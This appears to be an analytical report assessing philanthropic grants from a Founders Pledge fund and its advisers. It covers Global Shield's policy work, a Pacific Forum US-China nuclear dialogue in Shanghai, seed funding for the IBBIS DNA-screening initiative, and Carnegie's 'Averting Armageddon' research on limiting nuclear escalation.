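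The branch had previously called for a simpler version of the ministerial power, and the department's proposal moved toward one. This is weak evidence of the branch's influence, because an independent review of the infrastructure law had taken place in the meantime and the department may have wanted the change anyway. Good Ancestors Policy, another Australian group, shared Global Shield Australia's broader aims and had also urged the federal government to plan for catastrophes from all hazards.

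Global Shield has since begun working on NATO policy too. Jobe Solomon, a former Pentagon official, leads that work, according to RUSI's *Jobe Solomon*. Article 3 of the NATO treaty commits members to maintain their ability to resist an attack, and Solomon wants to turn their resilience commitments under it into enforceable standards. There is no sign yet that NATO has adopted this goal.

### What later funders paid for

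Larger sums followed the launch grant. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Global Shield* records $424,000 in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, then recommended two grants totaling $2.32 million over two years, for work starting with the United States and Australia. Longterm Wiki dates this support to February 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists one grant of $2.17 million. The $150,000 difference is probably the second grant.

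With the launch money, that comes to about $3.29 million, of which Founders Pledge's members and the Fund supplied 17%. None of these funders reports Global Shield's total budget or staff numbers. Open Philanthropy's support alone averages $1.16 million a year, about twice the launch grant, so the organisation has grown.

The later grants show that Global Shield survived and that experienced funders thought it worth supporting, but they show much less about its effect on policy. Open Philanthropy decided to fund the group when it had a short record, and may have been judging the team and the idea, much as Founders Pledge had. It also placed the grants under its work on AI and biosecurity, which suggests that the largest backer of this all-hazards group cared mostly about those two hazards.

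The later grants don't show how much difference the first one made. If the team would otherwise have broken up, the launch grant deserves some credit for everything Global Shield has done since. But Tallinn's grant shows that at least one other donor was willing to fund it by 2024. If Tallinn or someone else would have stepped in sooner, the $550,000 mainly gave the team more time to find other funding. Founders Pledge called the funding gap urgent, which supports the first possibility, but it hasn't said how long the team could have lasted without the grant or who else had been asked for money.

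The Fund seems to have shifted its focus away from Global Shield, which isn't among the ten projects that Founders Pledge lists for 2025. Founders Pledge now puts work on resilience to many hazards in an "Experimental" category, outside its three main areas. This needn't mean that it was disappointed with Global Shield, since a seed funder hopes that a larger funder will take over. Open Philanthropy's two years of support should run out around early 2027.

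## The advised grants on nuclear war and biosecurity

Most of the money the Fund's managers influenced in their first year came from outside donors and went to three projects: talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts, a new biosecurity organisation, and research on keeping a small nuclear war from becoming a large one.

### The Shanghai meeting

Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, received its $200,000 in September 2023. Grantable's *Pacific Forum International* lists a 2023 grant of the same amount from the Laidir Foundation for US-China nuclear dialogues, so Laidir was probably the outside donor.

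In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), Pacific Forum's president, David Santoro, traces such talks to the 2000s. The two governments had no nuclear dialogue of their own, so think tanks close to them tried to fill the gap. Pacific Forum worked with the US Naval Postgraduate School and two Chinese organisations, one affiliated with the army and the other with the foreign ministry. The US government stopped funding the talks in 2019, and then the pandemic prevented travel.

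The two sides met again in March 2024 for two days in a hotel conference room in Shanghai. According to Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024), the American side had about half a dozen delegates, including scholars and former officials. China sent scholars and analysts, several of them former army officers. The State Department knew about the meeting but didn't take part.

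The Americans raised the concern that China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it faced defeat in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Santoro told Reuters they were "convinced that they can prevail in a conventional fight" there. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't answer what China would do if it were losing. The Pentagon had said the previous October that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule.

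The basic position was not new either. Santoro recalls that in earlier rounds, Chinese experts had said that China had a no-first-use policy, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. The Shanghai delegates made this more specific by applying it to the most likely cause of a war with the United States, but they had no power to commit their government to it.

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that such talks could be "beneficial" but couldn't replace formal negotiations, which need participants who can speak with authority on closely held matters. The Chinese delegates and China's defence ministry didn't respond to Reuters, so the Reuters account of the discussion relies on two American participants. Santoro said both sides had been frustrated but saw reason to continue, and that they were planning more discussions for 2025.

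### Were these the only such talks?

In its review of 2023, Founders Pledge called these the only US-China dialogues specifically about strategic nuclear issues and nuclear stability. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a guide for donors published two months before the grant, said more cautiously that Pacific Forum hosted the only Track 2 dialogue explicitly on the subject "as far as we are aware", and that many other dialogues touched on it intermittently.

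That narrower claim holds up fairly well. Other unofficial talks resumed after the pandemic, but Reuters reported that only the Shanghai meeting dealt in detail with nuclear weapons and posture. Founders Pledge members helped pay for talks in Beijing in October 2023, for example, but those centred on the coming summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. There had been earlier nuclear talks, though. A committee of the US National Academies met Chinese counterparts for years and produced a glossary of nuclear terms with them in 2008.

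In a fundraising appeal, Founders Pledge called the dialogue the only one between the two countries on strategic nuclear issues. It presumably meant the only unofficial one, since it went on to describe the talks as Track 2. Taken literally, the claim was soon out of date, because the two governments held official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, four months before the Shanghai meeting. The official talks stalled soon afterwards.

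The appeal also attributed the dialogue's near-collapse to "funding gaps", but Santoro says that the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants declined sharply from 2018, and that much of the funding dried up as a result. If that's right, the lack of money was partly a symptom, and a donor who pays for the meetings still can't make Beijing send influential people.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, also gave Pacific Forum $288,000 in general support in 2023, according to Grantable. Carnegie Corporation lists research support for US-China nuclear dialogues among the intended uses of its grants to Pacific Forum. But it had supported Pacific Forum every year since 2020 without the meetings resuming in person, and the purpose and timing of the $200,000 grant closely fit the Shanghai meeting, so that grant probably made the meeting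 possible. It's less clear whether Pacific Forum would have found the money a year or two later, once travel to China had become easier.

### How unofficial talks are supposed to work

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, also by Ruhl, says people too often praise these talks for "building trust" without explaining how this changes what governments do. Ruhl suggests several ways it could happen. Experts can correct each other's mistaken beliefs and then brief their governments, or work out technical solutions that officials lack the time or political freedom to discuss. The contacts might also be useful in a crisis, or the talks might grow into official negotiations. Nearly all of this requires the right people to attend and someone to pass on what they learn, so Ruhl advises donors against funding talks with no connection to policymaking.

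The earlier rounds did clear up some misunderstandings. Santoro says the two sides found they were using the same words to mean different things. Chinese experts wouldn't say that their country was modernising its arsenal to strengthen "deterrence", because to them the word suggested blackmail. The two sides spent several rounds defining terms. The discussions improved, and more senior people joined, including Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons. By comparison, the officers Reuters mentions in Shanghai had all left the army.

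The talks did much less to bring about official negotiations. After Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2013, several Chinese experts said they would recommend an official nuclear dialogue to their government, but Beijing kept refusing one. Santoro thought it "most certainly unanswerable" whether the unofficial talks had moved the governments any closer or had merely been talk shops. This admission is more credible because Santoro runs the organisation that hosts the talks and had reason to claim more.

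Santoro also noted that long-standing ties between American and Russian experts had neither prevented nor limited the collapse in relations between those countries. In Santoro's view, reviving the Chinese talks would be almost pointless unless both sides treated official dialogue as an urgent goal. The Shanghai meeting doesn't look like a success by that standard. It took place after the official talks of November 2023, so it couldn't have led to them, and the official talks were still stalled when Reuters reported on the meeting in June 2024.

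Another risk is that one side will use the talks to mislead the other. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers demand evidence for claims about military capabilities and other facts. This is sensible for a claim about the range of a missile, for example, but no evidence that a Chinese scholar could bring to Shanghai would settle what China's leaders would do if they were losing a war.

The best argument for the grant is that it cost only $200,000, which even a small chance of preventing a dangerous misunderstanding between nuclear powers could justify. William Alberque, a nuclear policy analyst who wasn't involved, told Reuters it was important to keep talking with China "with absolutely no expectations". But the grant is a bet on future usefulness, since nobody has shown that the talks have yet changed either government's behaviour.

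In 2025 the Fund itself gave Pacific Forum $250,000 to launch talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts. Ruhl had recommended three-way talks in the 2023 guide as part of work on the nuclear "three body problem". The physicist James Scouras, who reviewed the guide, explained that forces large enough to deter one major nuclear power may be too small to deter two from attacking together. That could lead the United States to build more weapons, and its rivals to respond. Including Russia also makes sense because Chinese experts have long argued that the United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, should go first on arms control. In its 2025 report, Founders Pledge describes the dialogue's purpose but doesn't say whether the three sides have met.

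### The seed grant for IBBIS

In October 2023 an outside donor gave $3 million to set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which officially launched in February 2024. Founders Pledge lists the payment as seed funding for a new organisation and, in its review of 2023, names IBBIS as the organisation that an advised grant helped launch.

Founders Pledge was worried about pandemics much worse than Covid-19. Disease has caused mass death many times in history, and biotechnology has added the possibility of laboratory accidents and deliberately engineered pandemics. Ruhl thought analysts had more evidence here than with nuclear war, because they could base their estimates on the history of natural pandemics, even when estimating the risk of engineered ones. That history is a fairly rough guide, since an engineered pathogen might be quite unlike those in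 past outbreaks. Founders Pledge said it had found three new opportunities for donors in biosecurity that year, and it liked IBBIS because few others were working on international biosecurity rules and norms.

IBBIS's main product so far is the Common Mechanism, free software for DNA synthesis screening. Scientists routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening is meant to catch the rare order that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Screening costs money and can delay sales, so a supplier that screens carefully is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A free tool that any supplier can use reduces that disadvantage and could make it easier for governments to require screening. The code is also open, so outside experts can inspect it.

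In its review of 2024, Founders Pledge reported that IBBIS had launched the software and was looking for vulnerabilities and gaps in current screening practices. It didn't report how many suppliers used the software or what share of the world's orders they handled. Those figures matter more than the launch, because a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. Although the software is free, suppliers also need trained staff to decide what to do about suspicious orders. Any screening program can miss dangers its designers didn't anticipate, so somebody has to keep paying to update it.

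IBBIS might have existed without this grant, because the idea already had an established sponsor. Impala's profile *NUCLEAR THREAT INITIATIVE INC* credits the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with incubating IBBIS. NTI held an event about IBBIS's role at the Munich Security Conference in early 2023, months before the donor paid. The $3 million may have let IBBIS start sooner or on a larger scale, but Founders Pledge hasn't said what NTI would have done without the money.

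Founders Pledge had already given NTI's biology programme $15,000 from its Covid-19 fund in 2021. NTI used the money to help plan a new way of financing pandemic preparedness in poorer countries. According to Founders Pledge, the World Bank announced a new pandemic fund in 2022 "as a result", and that fund distributed $300 million in its first round. NTI's planning may have helped, but the World Bank had many other reasons to set up the fund during the Covid-19 pandemic. The IBBIS grant likewise can't be credited with every improvement in DNA screening since 2023.

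### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

In January 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, received a three-year grant of $2,504,000, about $835,000 a year, for a project called "Averting Armageddon". The grant belongs with the 2023 work because the advised total for that year can't be reached without it. According to Founders Pledge, the project is meant to develop and promote strategies to stop a limited nuclear exchange from growing into a war that destroys civilisation.

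This closely matches what Ruhl had urged donors to fund six months earlier. Ruhl's guide starts with how little anyone knows about nuclear war. Ruhl combined several forecasts to get a probability of just under 1% a year, but the guide also cites a plausible range of 0.1% to 10%. Experts also can't reliably say which policies reduce the risk, since there has only been one nuclear war to learn from.

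Ruhl was more confident that the damage grows faster than the size of the war. A country might survive a few nuclear explosions, but hundreds or thousands could put enough soot into the atmosphere to cause a "nuclear winter", with failed harvests far from the fighting, though scientists disagree about how severe it would be. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the largest wars, and keeping a small war from growing could be about as valuable as preventing it.

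Donors spend very little on work concerning what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off, which specialists call "right of boom". This work includes controlling escalation, negotiating an end to the war and feeding survivors. Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants and found that, even counting doubtful cases, such work received at most one-thirtieth of the money donors gave for nuclear issues. Ruhl also retells a story from the 1970s in which the strategist Herman Kahn had two junior people spend a couple of days on how to end a nuclear war, then told a Pentagon audience the following week that his institute had the world's leading experts on the subject.

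Ruhl suggested that this neglect might make a donation around thirty times more valuable. But that only follows if the two sorts of work are otherwise equally promising, and if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to what others have already spent. There is little evidence for either assumption. The figure also leaves out government spending. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, plans how to fight and limit a nuclear war, and Ruhl couldn't find out how much it spends on this. Ruhl acknowledged that neglect alone doesn't justify funding something.

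Some people think the work is futile because any nuclear war would escalate. Ruhl answered that nobody knows this, and that it would be reckless to have no plan if deterrence fails. A more worrying possibility is that the work could do harm, because leaders who believe they can keep a nuclear war small may be more willing to start one. Ruhl replied that wars can also start by accident, and that civil defence might make an attacker less certain of success.

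The chance of an all-out nuclear war is roughly the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon multiplied by the chance that the war then escalates. Research that halves the chance of escalation therefore reduces the risk of all-out war unless it also doubles the chance of first use. A think tank's project seems unlikely to do that. But halving the chance of escalation may be just as hard, particularly since, as Ruhl notes, Chinese and American experts seem to have very different beliefs about whether anyone can control a nuclear war.

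The Carnegie project follows from Ruhl's argument, but Carnegie was already interested in the subject. In August 2023 the Longtermism Fund, another charitable fund, announced $52,000 towards a series of Carnegie workshops on nuclear escalation, according to Giving What We Can. The workshops were likely to begin in January 2024. The advised grant, made that month, was 48 times larger than the Longtermism Fund's. Ruhl had also interviewed James Acton, who co-directs Carnegie's nuclear policy programme. Acton thought one-thirtieth was probably too high an estimate of what donors spent, and argued that Strategic Command's interest would make it easier to change policy. Acton was an obvious person to interview, but Carnegie stood to gain if donors agreed with him.

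Ruhl's example of what such research can achieve came from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for a Harvard study, led by the future defence secretary Ash Carter, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country fell apart. Congress then funded a programme that helped eliminate more than 7,500 warheads. Ruhl put the foundations' spending at up to $10 million and gave them 10% of the credit for $5 billion in government spending, a return of fifty to one. The 10% is a guess, and the senators behind the law were already considering it before they saw the study. The case is also one of the most successful in the history of philanthropy, so it is weak evidence of what a typical policy grant achieves.

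In its description of "Averting Armageddon", Founders Pledge doesn't credit the project with any publication or policy change. *Optimal Deterrence* (Acton, 2025) proposed changes to American nuclear strategy that would reduce the risks of escalation and arms racing while keeping the benefits of deterrence. The report came out about halfway through the three years and covers some of the same topics, but it also deals with proliferation and the cost of new weapons, and Founders Pledge doesn't link it to the grant.

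In 2025 the Fund returned to the subject, granting $400,000 of its own money to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, for research on ending nuclear wars. This time Founders Pledge explicitly connects the grant to Ruhl's argument. It says its staff and the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis developed the proposal from Ruhl's research. Choosing a conservative partner also followed the guide's advice to include hawkish institutions in nuclear research that a Republican administration might listen to.
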